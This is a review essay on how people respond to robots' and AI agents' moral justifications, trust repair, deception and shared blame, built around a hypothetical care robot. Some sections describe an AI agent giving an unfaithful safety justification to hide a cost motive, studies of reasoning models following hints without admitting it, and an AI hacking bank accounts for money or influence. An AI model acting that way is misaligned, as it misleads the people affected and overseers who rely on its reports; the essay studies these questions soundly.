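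She might also trust the robot more because she can now predict it. She knows that it will put a life before a secret, so she knows what not to tell it. She can trust it in this way without admiring its morals, because "trustworthy" covers several qualities. Malle's *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?* describes a study in which people sorted 41 words and phrases related to trust into as many groups as they liked, and 74% made four or more. The analysis produced five clusters. Malle treats two of them, competent and reliable, as trust in performance, and the other three, ethical, transparent and benevolent, as moral trust. A robot that names its norm could seem more transparent or reliable without seeming any more ethical.

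According to Malle, about 20% of people decline to judge robots on moral trustworthiness, and more decline if the robot looks simple. An average rating of a robot's moral trustworthiness therefore describes only the people who think the question makes sense. The same is true of average blame ratings if researchers exclude people who reject the premise.

### Other possible causes

Comparing justifications with explanations rules out some rival causes. The robot responds to criticism in both cases, so responding cannot account for any advantage of justifications over explanations. But a justification can also be longer than an explanation, sound more considerate, and reveal more about the robot, and the comparison does not rule out these causes.

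Researchers can easily match the two accounts in length by adding details about the pulse monitor to the explanation. Politeness needs more care because it does not always help. Hanson and colleagues describe work by Jackson in which people liked a robot less if the politeness of its response did not match the seriousness of a norm violation. If the robot gave a very polite account of a broken promise, Martin's sister might think it didn't take the matter seriously. To test whether politeness matters, researchers could present each account in a polite and a plain version.

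Added information is harder to remove, because a justification has to tell people which norm the robot upheld. Researchers could instead have the robot name a value unrelated to the choice, for example by saying that it messaged the nurse because punctuality is important. If this worked as well as naming Martin's safety, people would be rewarding the robot for sounding principled; otherwise, the content of the norm must matter.

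Another set of experiments, reported in *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors*, suggests that a robot's explanations may have limited influence on how people judge it. The robot did something morally ambiguous and said it was advancing itself, advancing others, or doing what was good, logical or normal. The explanation did not significantly affect how moral or trustworthy the robot seemed to participants who watched it on video, and it had small effects on those in the same room. People held the robot less responsible for behaviour concerning liberty or oppression if it said it had done what was normal. Participants whose own explanation of the behaviour differed from the robot's wanted to keep farther away from it.

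At least two of these explanations, advancing others and doing good, appeal to values. If naming a value were enough, they should have worked better than an appeal to logic. But "it was good" leaves out which norm the robot put first and what it gave up, both of which are clear from "your life mattered more than the secret." There is also little disapproval for an explanation to reduce if the behaviour was ambiguous to begin with. The experiments therefore don't directly contradict Phillips and Malle, but they suggest that a vague appeal to goodness will not have the same effect as a specific justification.

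### Whether the same words work for a human

The previous dilemmas suggest that a justification should reduce blame for a robot more than for a human, which would narrow the gap in blame between them. If people already assume that a human has good reasons, they learn little when the human states them and much more when a robot does.

Malle lists the effect of justifications on trust under moral disagreement as a finding for both humans and robots, so it does not seem to be unique to machines. But the prediction is about the size of the effect. To test it, researchers would have to compare a human carer and a robot when both give the same justification and when both say nothing. If the prediction is right, the gap in blame should be widest when both are silent.

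The same justification may also be less believable when a robot gives it. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch study offers that seem too generous. Without a sufficient explanation, people tend to imagine "phantom costs" (hidden risks or bad intentions), whether the offer comes from a human or a robot. In earlier studies, the agent offered people a cookie and two dollars, and explained that it had already eaten cookies with friends. Lebrun and colleagues point out that this explanation is implausible from a robot. The same problem could arise in moral dilemmas, and would if an AI claimed to have acted out of fear. An appeal to Martin's safety makes sense from either a human or a robot.

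People may give a robot little moral credit even when its reason is plausible. In the military field study *Robots in the moral loop*, participants received advice on an ethical decision from either a robot or a human. Those advised by the robot often questioned whether it had any moral understanding, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some refused to credit its moral reasoning even when its advice matched their own view. By contrast, Phillips and Malle's participants regained some trust in a robot whose choice they opposed. The military participants had more reason to be cautious than someone judging a robot's past action, because they might have relied on the robot's advice in a decision of their own.

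### Missing a danger or accepting a risk

Most research on repairing trust in robots concerns errors and technical failures, but a robot in a dilemma has usually acted by choice. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared errors with choices. Participants carried out a simulated military mission on a computer with a virtual human or robot partner that led the way and warned them about danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner told them either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk.

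The researchers repeatedly measured three kinds of trustworthiness during the task: ability (having the skills for the job), benevolence (caring about the participant's welfare) and integrity (following principles that the participant accepts). The partner that admitted an error regained trust on all three, while the partner that had chosen the risk regained it only on ability. Results did not differ between the human and robot partners, so this experiment gives no sign that people forgive a human's calculated risk more readily than a robot's.

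In Austin's terms, the partner that missed the threat gave an excuse, which repaired more trust than the other partner's account of choosing the fast route, something close to a justification. The experiment answers a different question from Phillips and Malle's, whose result seems to conflict with it. Phillips and Malle compared a justification with an explanation, while Kox and colleagues compared accounts of different conduct. In one account, the partner would have protected participants if it could, and in the other, it had knowingly led them into danger. The result shows that people forgive an error more easily than a choice. It cannot show that a partner who made such a choice should have kept quiet about the reason, or that a better justification would have failed.

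The choice had put the participants themselves at risk. A partner that says it put the mission first implies that their safety mattered less to it, which is evidence against its benevolence however good the mission was. Martin's position is different because the robot broke its promise for his sake. He could be furious and still believe that it cares what happens to him. A justification may therefore restore moral trust more easily in a listener who benefits from the norm the robot upheld than in one who is harmed by it. Researchers could test this by giving the same justification to the person who benefited, the person who was harmed, and a bystander.

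Kox and colleagues' finding about ability partly fits the idea that people credit a robot with competence after a choice they dislike, since a partner that deliberately took a fast route can evidently plan one. But Phillips and Malle mean competence at making trustworthy decisions, not just at planning routes, and the military participants did not go back to believing that their partner's principles were acceptable.

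Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, describe the evidence on other ways for robots to repair trust, through apologies, denials and promises, as mixed. They suggest this may be partly because some repairs work better for people who believe a robot can feel emotion, and others for people who believe it has intentions. Justifications should depend more on the belief in intentions, because a justification makes sense only if the robot acted for a reason, whereas an apology seems hollow if the robot cannot feel regret.

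*Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, found that violations of integrity damaged moral trust more, while failures of competence affected trust in performance. After either kind of violation, a denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* compared apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence after moral and performance violations and, as its title indicates, recommends compensation. These studies don't show whether naming a norm would repair trust better than making amends. A robot could do both, for instance by justifying its message to the nurse and offering to help Martin sort out his tablets.

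### Refusing a command

A robot can also give its reasons when it refuses an order, before anyone has been harmed. Hanson and colleagues studied orders that a robot should not carry out and could not easily carry out. In their example, Alice has forgotten her computer and asks Pepper, a humanoid robot, to fetch Bob's backpack so that she can try to guess the password to his laptop. Pepper could say that helping her break into the laptop would be wrong, that its arm motors are too weak to carry a backpack, or both.

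If Pepper gives only the moral reason, Alice may think it can carry the backpack. If it mentions only its weak motors, she may think a stronger robot would have helped her steal. Giving both reasons avoids these misunderstandings but takes longer, and mentioning weak motors alongside theft could make the theft seem less serious.

In the experiment, participants saw videos of someone giving an unethical command to Nao, a small humanoid robot, and chose the response they preferred. The researchers varied how wrong and how difficult the command was by telling Nao to push a cup onto a woman called Gabbie, drop it on her, or throw it at her, with the cup empty, full of water, or full of hot coffee. The results suggest that robots should consistently give the moral reason when refusing. Whether they should also mention what they cannot do depends on the context.

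These commands make it hard to separate difficulty from wrongness. Pushing, dropping and throwing were meant to differ in difficulty, but throwing a cup of hot coffee at somebody also seems worse than pushing it onto them. A preference for more moral language in the harder cases could therefore reflect the greater wrong. The experiment also measured which answer people wanted to hear, which may not predict how much they blame or trust the robot. For example, Alice might prefer to hear that the robot's motors are too weak because she doesn't want to be told that her request was wrong.

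The preference for moral reasons may be compatible with the result of the military mission, in which admitting an inability restored more trust than admitting a choice. The difference may lie in what each answer leads people to expect if the robot becomes more capable. A partner that missed a threat will presumably give better warnings once it has better sensors, but a robot that refuses to throw hot coffee only because its arm is too weak may throw it once it has a stronger arm. People who care about what a robot will do next therefore have good reason to accept "I couldn't" in the first case and to want "I shouldn't" in the second.

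The kind of moral reason a robot gives may also matter. Hanson and colleagues describe a comparison by Wen and others between refusals that cite a norm ("it would be a violation of...") and refusals that cite a role, in which the robot says it would not be a good teammate if it obeyed. In related work by Wen, people's preferences between such reasons depended on the context. The care robot could defend its message to the nurse by citing a duty to protect life or by saying what a good carer would do, and these reasons might appeal to different people.

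### How a planner can produce a justification

Some machines can make acceptable moral decisions without being able to justify them. Delphi is a program trained to respond to moral questions. Participants who tried it, through a humanlike robot or on a web page, rated its moral competence highly and considered it trustworthy. But it fell short because it did not justify its decisions, and participants hesitated to rely on such systems in future. This shows that people can want a justification even when they approve of the answers, though it doesn't prove that a justification would have removed their hesitation.

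A robot can justify its choices more directly if its designers write its norms as explicit rules. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Scheutz and others, 2019) describes a way to do this with rules in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold always, eventually, or until something else happens. A planner looks for the course of action that satisfies the rules as fully as possible. If somebody asks why the robot did not do something else, the program works out what the alternative would have involved, compares the rules that each course breaks, and explains the result in English.

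A simplified version for Martin's robot might have two rules, with invented weights for how bad it is to break them:

- Never repeat a confidence (weight 3).
- Never leave a patient in danger without help (weight 10).

A plan's penalty is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks. Persuading Martin to call the nurse himself has a penalty of 0, so the planner tries that first. If he refuses, the robot messages the nurse, because that has a penalty of 3 and keeping quiet has a penalty of 10. If Martin asks why it did not keep his secret, the program finds the plan with the lowest penalty that would have kept it, which is to stay quiet and break the second rule. The robot can then say, "If I had kept your secret, I would have left you in danger without help, and preventing that matters more than keeping a secret." This answer names the norm the robot upheld and the one it violated, and both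 come from the same comparison that led to the choice.

In one of Kasenberg and colleagues' sample dialogues, a person asks a robot why it did not leave a store while holding everything. The robot answers by describing what it would have done, starting with picking up the glasses. The researchers compared their full method for producing such answers with two variants, using 89 sets of ratings. People rated the full method's answers more intelligible than those of either variant (*p* < .001 for both), and the choice of method accounted for about a quarter of the variation in these ratings.

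The result for trust was weaker. People rated the statement "I trust this robot's ability to obey norms in a principled way", and the method accounted for about 12% of the variation in their ratings. The difference between the full method and one of the variants fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = .060). The statement is about obeying norms, which is what the robot's answers describe, so a high rating does not mean people would trust the robot with their secrets or their safety.

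A planner of this kind can explain its choice accurately, but its norms are only as good as the rules and weights that people give it. If the manufacturer added a rule to earn the alert fee whenever possible and gave it a weight of 20, the planner would message the nurse about every trivial complaint. When asked, it could accurately name that rule, so Martin would at least learn why his secrets kept reaching the nurse. A large neural network usually has no such list of rules. It can still produce a sentence about protecting his life, but the sentence alone doesn't guarantee that this reason played any part in the choice.

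## Justifications that are false, persuasive or not accepted

Suppose Martin's care agency lets an AI agent plan its home visits. The agent cancels his night visits and writes to his sister, "Waking Martin at two in the morning makes a fall more likely, and his safety comes first." In fact, it cancelled them because night visits cost the agency three times as much as day visits.

The justification is accepted if Martin's sister thinks it is a good enough reason. It is morally sound if, given the true facts, the norm it appeals to outweighs what the agent gave up. It is faithful if it states what actually produced the choice. The message to Martin's sister is unfaithful, but she may well accept it, and it may be sound, since an undisturbed night might be safer for Martin than a visit. If the agent had admitted that it was saving money, the justification would have been faithful, but she would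 probably have rejected it.

Researchers can ask people whether they accept a justification. Whether it is sound depends on the facts about falls and on how much weight safety deserves. Testing whether it is faithful to the agent's actual reasons requires examining the agent, for example by pricing night visits the same as day visits and seeing whether the agent still cancels the night visits.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of a faithful account as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". The agent fails in both of the ways the paper warns about, by stating something that was not part of its reasoning and by leaving out something that causally mattered.

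Suppose that the agency has 100 patients with night visits. For 80 of them, unbroken sleep is safer, but the other 20 need somebody to turn them in bed or check their breathing. The agent cancels all 100 visits and cites safety each time. A supervisor who reviews five random cases has about one chance in three of seeing only sensible decisions. Even if she finds a bad one, she will think that the agent misjudged the patient's safety and will correct its medical information, which won't change its decisions. With a faithful justification, she would have known that cost decided the matter, so she could have predicted that the agent would also fail other patients who need expensive care, and corrected the right fault.

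### Three robot deceptions

The agent's message is a lie about its own reasons, but robots can also deceive people about other things, and that deception may need its own justification. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, including Phillips and Malle, 2024) reports a study in which 498 online participants each read one of three stories. In one, Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks a medical robot when her husband will be home. He died three years ago, but the robot tells her that he will be home soon. In another, a cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly films a guest called Alex. In the third, a shop robot that cannot feel anything complains to a colleague, Anita, that carrying a couch will leave it sore.

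Participants rated how deceptive the robot was and how much they approved of its behavior. The researchers also asked, "How would you justify what the robot did?" and sorted the answers into recurring themes, such as preventing harm.

| Deception | Approval (−100 to 100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Gave one of the common justifications | Said it could not be justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling Maria that her husband will be home soon | 22.7 | 62.4 | 58% | 6% |
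| Secretly filming Alex | −74.6 | 78.3 | 24% | 36% |
| Complaining of soreness | −39.3 | 60.4 | 27% | 23% |

People found the lie to Maria and the complaints to Anita about equally deceptive but approved only of the lie, so how deceptive each seemed doesn't explain the difference in approval. Most people who justified the lie said it prevented harm or spared Maria's feelings. However, approval was mild on average and varied widely (standard deviation 59.4), so a sizeable minority probably disapproved.

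The three stories differ in more than the kind of deception. The lie to Maria benefits her, while the filming benefits someone other than Alex, and people may have been judging who benefits. Maria also cannot accept or reject the justification for the lie, because hearing it would reveal that her husband is dead.

The story about Alex gives no reason for the robot's filming, but it mentions recent robberies in the area. Twenty-three participants suggested that the robot was filming for security, and 15 thought it was checking the quality of its cleaning. If the robot had given either of these respectable reasons itself, some people would presumably have found it plausible, whether or not it was true.

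The researchers also asked whether anyone else in the story had deceived somebody. More than three quarters of participants said no about Maria's robot, and about as many said no about the robot in the shop, but only 20% said no about the filming. According to the paper's abstract, people traced the filming more to the robot's "designers", but 111 of the 161 participants named the owner or manager of the house, and only 16 named the programmer or creator.

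### Reasons that change moral judgments

A justification can also change what people think is right. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) cites research in which people considered moral advice from language models better than advice from professional ethicists. Preferring the advice doesn't show that it changed anyone's judgment. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such changes in a Moscow laboratory.

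Their 165 participants judged 18 dilemmas from the trolley family. In 12 of these, everyone except a control group first heard an answer that the researchers had chosen to go against common moral opinion. One group heard it from six other people on a video call, who were secretly working for the researchers. Another heard it from a synthetic voice, supposedly an AI. A third group heard the same voice add a reason of one or two sentences, such as that the chosen option "preserves more lives". Each of these three groups had 41 or 42 members.

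On the study's conformity index, a lower score means more conformity. The average score was 1.56 with the AI that gave only answers, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons, and 1.12 with the human majority. The difference between the two AIs was large (*d* = 0.80). Among participants who faced the human majority, 56% of spoken answers differed from the ones they wrote privately, compared with 2.6% among those who heard the AI's reasons. People who agreed with the AI aloud therefore seem to have meant it, while many who agreed with the human majority were only avoiding disapproval.

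Venerina and colleagues conclude that an AI that gives reasons influences people about as much as a human majority does, but their groups were too small to show this. The difference was not significant (*d* = 0.22, *p* = .60), but a study with groups of about 40 would detect a difference of that size only about one time in six.

A more basic problem is that the paper describes the index as distance from answers "derived from the control group", but also treats a small distance as conformity to the scripted answers, which were supposed to oppose the control group's. If the first description is right, the result is reversed, and the reasons left people closer to their ordinary views. The interviews support the researchers' reading, that reasons made people conform more to the AI. Participants who heard no reasons often thought the AI was wrong or badly trained, while some who heard reasons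 described it as a guide. One said that it had made the right position clearer, and that the decision was still entirely their own. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the change, since it calls the scripted answers deontological (based on duties and rules) but says that the AI moved people towards utilitarian choices. The experiment suggests that a short reason makes an AI more persuasive, but it needs repeating with a clearer measure.

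The reasons had their effect without being a faithful account of how the AI chose. The AI was a set of recordings, and the researchers had picked its answers before writing reasons to fit them. The comparison also doesn't show whether the content of the reasons mattered or whether any learned-sounding sentence would have had the same effect. Researchers could test this by adding a group that hears reasons unrelated to the dilemma.

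### Norms that weaken after a robot's question

A robot may influence moral judgments without giving any reason. Many dialogue systems ask what an ambiguous command refers to before considering whether the command is acceptable. So if somebody tells a robot to knock over "the computer" and there are two, it may ask which one, which suggests that it's willing to knock one over even if it never would.

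Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018) tested this in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, using written descriptions of a robot ordered to destroy one of two important laboratory computers. After the 47 participants read the robot's clarifying question, their average rating of how permissible the destruction was rose from 2.4 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale. They also became more likely to think the robot considered it permissible (3.1 to 4.6). But the study had no control group, so giving the ratings twice could have caused some of the change.

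*Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) added a control group and used videos of the humanoid robot Pepper. Half of the 58 participants saw a man ask Pepper to knock over a computer, and half saw him ask it to inspect one. In both videos, Pepper asked whether he meant the one on the left or the right. Ratings of how permissible it was to knock over a computer rose about one standard deviation more in the group that saw the destructive request. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 0.5 to 1.6 standard deviations.

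The control group doesn't show that Pepper's question caused the change, because the man's request was different too. As Jackson and Williams acknowledge, viewers may have concluded from the request alone that knocking over a computer was acceptable. A third version, in which Pepper refuses the destructive request, would separate the two causes. Viewers may also have changed their minds about the facts rather than the norm, for example by deciding that the computers were broken or worthless. They could then think it permissible to knock the computers over and still believe that nobody should destroy valuable equipment.

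If the question did weaken the norm, justifications might do so too, since the agent openly claims that a norm can be overridden. But they may do less damage than the question, because in a good justification the agent names the norm it broke and limits the exception. When the care robot tells Martin that his life mattered more than the secret, it implies that secrets matter. If it told him that sharing health information is always fine, he might start to care less about confidentiality in general. Researchers could test this by asking people how wrong it would be to break the same promise for a trivial reason, before and after they hear each justification.

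### Whether a model's stated reasons produced its answer

The best evidence on faithfulness comes from language models. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long line of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In a common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint almost certainly caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

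Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that an earlier study by Chen and others found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young ran the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size.

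Models least often acknowledged hints that appealed to social pressure. They acknowledged 35.5% of hints in which the model was told it had given the same answer before and 53.9% of those that cited a Stanford professor, compared with 79.4% of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result. He suggests as possible reasons that his hints were more explicit, that the model had changed, and that his judge was more lenient. The judge was an AI model, and classifying the same answers another way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Even so, every model in the study sometimes followed a hint without saying so. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews the wider evidence and concludes that reasoning models are more faithful than other language models but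 "far from perfect".

An unfaithful chain of thought can still be persuasive. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), models that respond to an irrelevant cue, such as the order of the options, tend to make up a logical-sounding argument that hides the cue's influence. Martin's sister would also find it hard to tell that the message about falls is unfaithful, because nothing in it looks wrong.

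People who use a reasoning model often see only its final answer. In a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both the reasoning and the answer for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had followed one. Such words appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B used them in its reasoning in 93% of its 819 cases, but never in its answers. Keyword matching is crude, since a model can use a word like "source" without admitting that it followed the hint. An answer may also leave out the hint simply because it is short. Young suggests that the gap results from training that rewards only the final answer, rather than from an intention to deceive.

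If the agent that cancelled Martin's visits is like these models, its reasoning may mention the price of night visits even though its message to his sister does not. A supervisor who can read the reasoning would then catch some false justifications that the family cannot, but cost may still have affected the decision even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

These tests used factual questions with a planted cause for the model's answer. In moral dilemmas, the cause of a model's choice is rarely known, so researchers have compared the reasons that models give with the choices they make. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) used 640 versions of a dilemma about whom a self-driving car should save. Models were asked either to reason and then decide, or to decide and then give their reasons. An AI judge sorted the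 reasons into those about outcomes, such as saving more lives, and those about duties and rules, such as treating everyone equally.

Models cited outcomes more when they gave reasons after deciding. The share of reasons about outcomes then exceeded the share about duties by 0.23, compared with 0.05 when they reasoned first. Yet models that decided first were less likely to save the larger group, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 means always saving it, compared with 0.79 when they reasoned first. Both results can be true because reasons about outcomes include a person's future contribution as well as the number of lives. The reasons models gave before deciding also predicted their choices better. Samway and colleagues think that reasons given afterwards may serve to satisfy a demand for explanation, but they do not claim to have shown what caused the choices. Martin's sister usually gets reasons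 of this kind because she asks after the visit has been cancelled.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for mismatches between reasons and choices in more than 600 answers by 13 models to six moral dilemmas. They used Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. AI judges placed 86% of the models' answers in the two highest stages, where the researchers put about 20% of human answers. Reasons and choices mostly matched, but some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers associated with lower stages. That mismatch is weak evidence that the stated reasons weren't the real ones, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people at different stages can make the same choice. The uniformity of the reasons is more informative,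 because if nearly every answer appeals to universal principles, an overseer learns little from the appeal about why a model chose one option over another.

*Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) compared 14 models on 27 moral dilemmas, with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning made the models' justifications more coherent but could also move their decisions further from human norms.

### Disarming criticism or inviting it

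The drop in disapproval that Phillips and Malle measured is useful when the robot chose well. But a justification may also work when the robot chose badly, and silence criticism that somebody ought to hear. If Martin's sister complained about the cancelled visits, the agency might check its other night patients and discover that some were in danger, and she is unlikely to complain if the message about falls satisfies her. A company that tested several messages and kept whichever produced the fewest complaints would end up with the most soothing one, whether or not it was true.

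But a justification also gives critics something to contest. If the agent says only that it has cancelled the visits, Martin's sister can object, but she has no claim to check. Once it cites safety, she can ask for evidence that night visits cause falls, or argue that the risk of Martin lying ill and alone until morning matters more. She can also ask whether safety was the real reason. *Position* (2026) describes a way to test this in language models by changing the factor the model called decisive and checking whether its answer changes as its reasoning implies. In Martin's case, the agency could tell the agent that he sleeps through the visits and has no trouble with falls. If it still cancels them, safety was not the deciding factor. The agency could also tell it that night visits cost no more than day visits. If it then keeps them, the deciding factor was probably cost.

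The objection concerns people who are satisfied with the justification. They have no reason to test it, so lower disapproval may mean that fewer people do. The reply holds for critics who remain unconvinced, and best for those who can run the agent again with different facts. Martin's sister has only one decision and one message, so she would need the agency or an inspector to run the test for her.

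## How blame is shared between a machine and the people using it

Most harms that involve a machine also involve somebody who was using or supervising it. Psychologists have mainly used stories about cars to study how people divide the blame, and two of the best-known studies seem to contradict each other. Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) found, as their title states, that *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blame an automated car more than a human driver for the same mistake.

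### One driver or two

In Awad and colleagues' main stories, two drivers share control of a car that kills a pedestrian. The main driver steers, and the backup driver watches and is meant to step in if the main driver makes a mistake. Either can be a human or a machine. For example, Tesla's Autopilot steers while a human watches, and Toyota's Guardian watches while a human steers. In some stories only the backup makes a mistake, by swerving off a safe course and into the pedestrian. In others both do, because the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the backup doesn't step in. Participants rated each driver separately, from 0 to 100, for blame and for causing the death, and the researchers analysed the blame and causation ratings together.

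When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. In the first study, with 786 Americans, making the mistake added 64 points to a driver's rating, and being human added only 2. When both made mistakes, the human received about 17 points more than the machine, and a second study found almost the same gap. The gap arose mainly because the machine's rating fell when a human was involved. In the second study, a fully automated car that failed to avoid a pedestrian received 75.6 points. For the same mistake, the machine received 59.5 points with a human as its backup and 48.5 when it was the human's backup.

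Franklin and colleagues had participants read stories in which a single driver, either a human or a machine, made the same mistake and crashed. The first study had 198 participants and the second had 317, and each participant judged five or six crashes. People blamed the machine more in both studies, although the result for simple driving situations in the second was inconclusive. They blamed both kinds of driver less in harder situations. In the second study, average blame per crash was about 73 points in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones. The researchers had expected people to be especially lenient toward machines in unfamiliar situations, which are hard for software, but people were not.

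Both results can be true because the studies made different comparisons. Franklin and colleagues compared a machine driving alone with a human driving alone, while Awad and colleagues mainly compared a machine and a human in the same crash. People may blame a lone machine heavily because there is no human in the car to blame, then shift some of that blame to a human when the story includes one. Awad and colleagues suggest that this shift happens because people prefer to explain an event by somebody's voluntary act rather than by a physical cause, and may not be sure which of these an AI's driving is.

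Missing information may also lead people to blame machines more. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, told 2,647 people about a collision at a busy intersection between another car and either a human taxi driver or a self-driving car. The story deliberately left the cause unclear. At first participants blamed the self-driving car slightly more (64.0 against 59.8, *d* = 0.16), but the difference disappeared after they learned five facts, such as whether the driver had foreseen the crash and whether it had tried to prevent it.

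This doesn't prove that the facts corrected a prejudice against machines. The researchers chose the facts at random, so about half of the participants learned that the driver had hit the other car on purpose, which could outweigh a four-point difference. Franklin and colleagues considered another explanation, that people blame machines more because they expect them to drive better, but their participants thought the machine was slightly more likely to make a mistake. That result is hard to interpret because participants answered after reading about several crashes.

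The conflict also shrinks when the samples are more representative. Awad and colleagues rewrote their two-mistake stories as newspaper articles and gave them to 375 online workers, who blamed the human 10.7 points more than the machine. They then gave the same articles to 2,000 people chosen to represent the American population, and the gap fell to 2.6 points. Since the articles and questions had not changed, the difference must come largely from who answered. The public therefore blames the human only slightly more than the machine, at least in these stories.

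The tendency to blame the driver may be stronger after real crashes. When a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in 2016 and killed its occupant, rumours spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence for this. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that it is unreasonable to expect such drivers to stay alert and take over at once. Blaming them anyway puts them in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Awad and colleagues fear that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers, which studies with mock jurors could test.

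### The agent that broke the norm

Meier and colleagues also studied harms with two contributors, but in their stories the human and the machine acted independently, and neither supervised the other. Their three studies had 628 participants in total and used stories about driving, medicine and the military. In the first two, participants blamed humans and machines alike for violating a norm, as described above. In the third, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, regardless of which was human.

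The result about norms agrees with Awad and colleagues' stories in which only one driver made a mistake, but differs from those in which both did, where the human's presence lowered the machine's blame. Supervision could explain only part of this difference. A human who shares control of a car with a machine has accepted a duty to watch the road, while two agents who act independently have no duty to correct each other. If supervision explained all of the difference, people might blame a machine backup more when its human main driver made the first mistake, but Awad and colleagues' participants blamed the machine less than the human in either role.

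### Innocent requests and harmful methods

A user may give an AI a task and leave the choice of method entirely to it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, first told 50 people about a user who asks an AI to make money, which the AI does by hacking into bank accounts. Participants gave the AI 78.4 points of blame and the user 45.0, on separate scales from 0 to 100. They also thought the AI had been better able to foresee the losses. Of their explanations for the ratings, 26% mentioned intent or foresight, 20% the AI's autonomy, and 18% a broken norm.

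The second study varied how much the AI decided. When the user told it to make money by hacking bank accounts, participants gave the user 86.7 points of blame and the AI 47.4. When the user asked only for money, they blamed the AI more (73.7) than the user (49.7). In a third version, the AI decided on its own to seek influence, concluded that it needed money, and hacked the accounts. The ratings were almost the same (73.2 for the AI and 49.4 for the user), even though this user had not asked for money. Participants may have blamed the user for having anything to do with such a system, or they may have chosen a number near the middle because they didn't know how to answer.

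The third study swapped the roles, so an AI gave the instruction and a human carried it out. The table combines its results with those of the second study.

| What the agent did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.8 | 57.3 |
| Carried out that instruction | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Told the other only to make money | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Was told only to make money, and chose to hack bank accounts | 93.9 | 73.8 |

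People blamed the human 20 to 40 points more than the AI for each action, which conflicts with Meier and colleagues' finding that blame does not depend on who is human. The human and AI figures in each row come from different studies, and people were not randomly assigned between them, but differences between the samples are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

Carro and Lagnado attribute the gaps to autonomy. A human ordered to hack a bank can refuse, so obeying is partly his own choice, whereas an AI that obeys may seem to have had no alternative. As this explanation predicts, the gap is largest for carrying out an order (40 points) and smallest for choosing the method (20 points). The explanation also fits the earlier research that *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reviews, in which people blamed autonomous systems more than systems that rely on human input. Meier and colleagues' machines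 acted independently, so participants may have seen them as free to do otherwise. But a gap of 20 points remains even when the AI chose the crime, and autonomy explains that only if people doubt that an AI's choices are really its own.

The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. Including the company lowered the user's ratings, especially when the user had asked only for money, but left the AI's almost unchanged. Carro and Lagnado concluded that adding a human party affects only how people judge the other humans. In the fifth study, however, the user's blame also fell when the added party was a machine. The researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the request was innocent, the user's blame fell to 28.2 points, although the user had done the same thing as before.

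### Separate ratings and shares of a total

The ratings in these studies add up to more than 100 because participants rated each party on its own scale. Other surveys could ask people to divide 100% of the blame among the parties. To show how much this choice matters, the table converts the fifth study's ratings for an innocent request into shares by dividing each by the total.

| Party | Rating, one AI | Share, one AI | Rating, two components | Share, two components |
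|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 49.7 | 40% | 28.2 | 16% |
| AI | 73.8 | 60% | | |
| Language model | | | 69.9 | 39% |
| Tool | | | 79.3 | 45% |
| Total | 123.5 | 100% | 177.4 | 100% |

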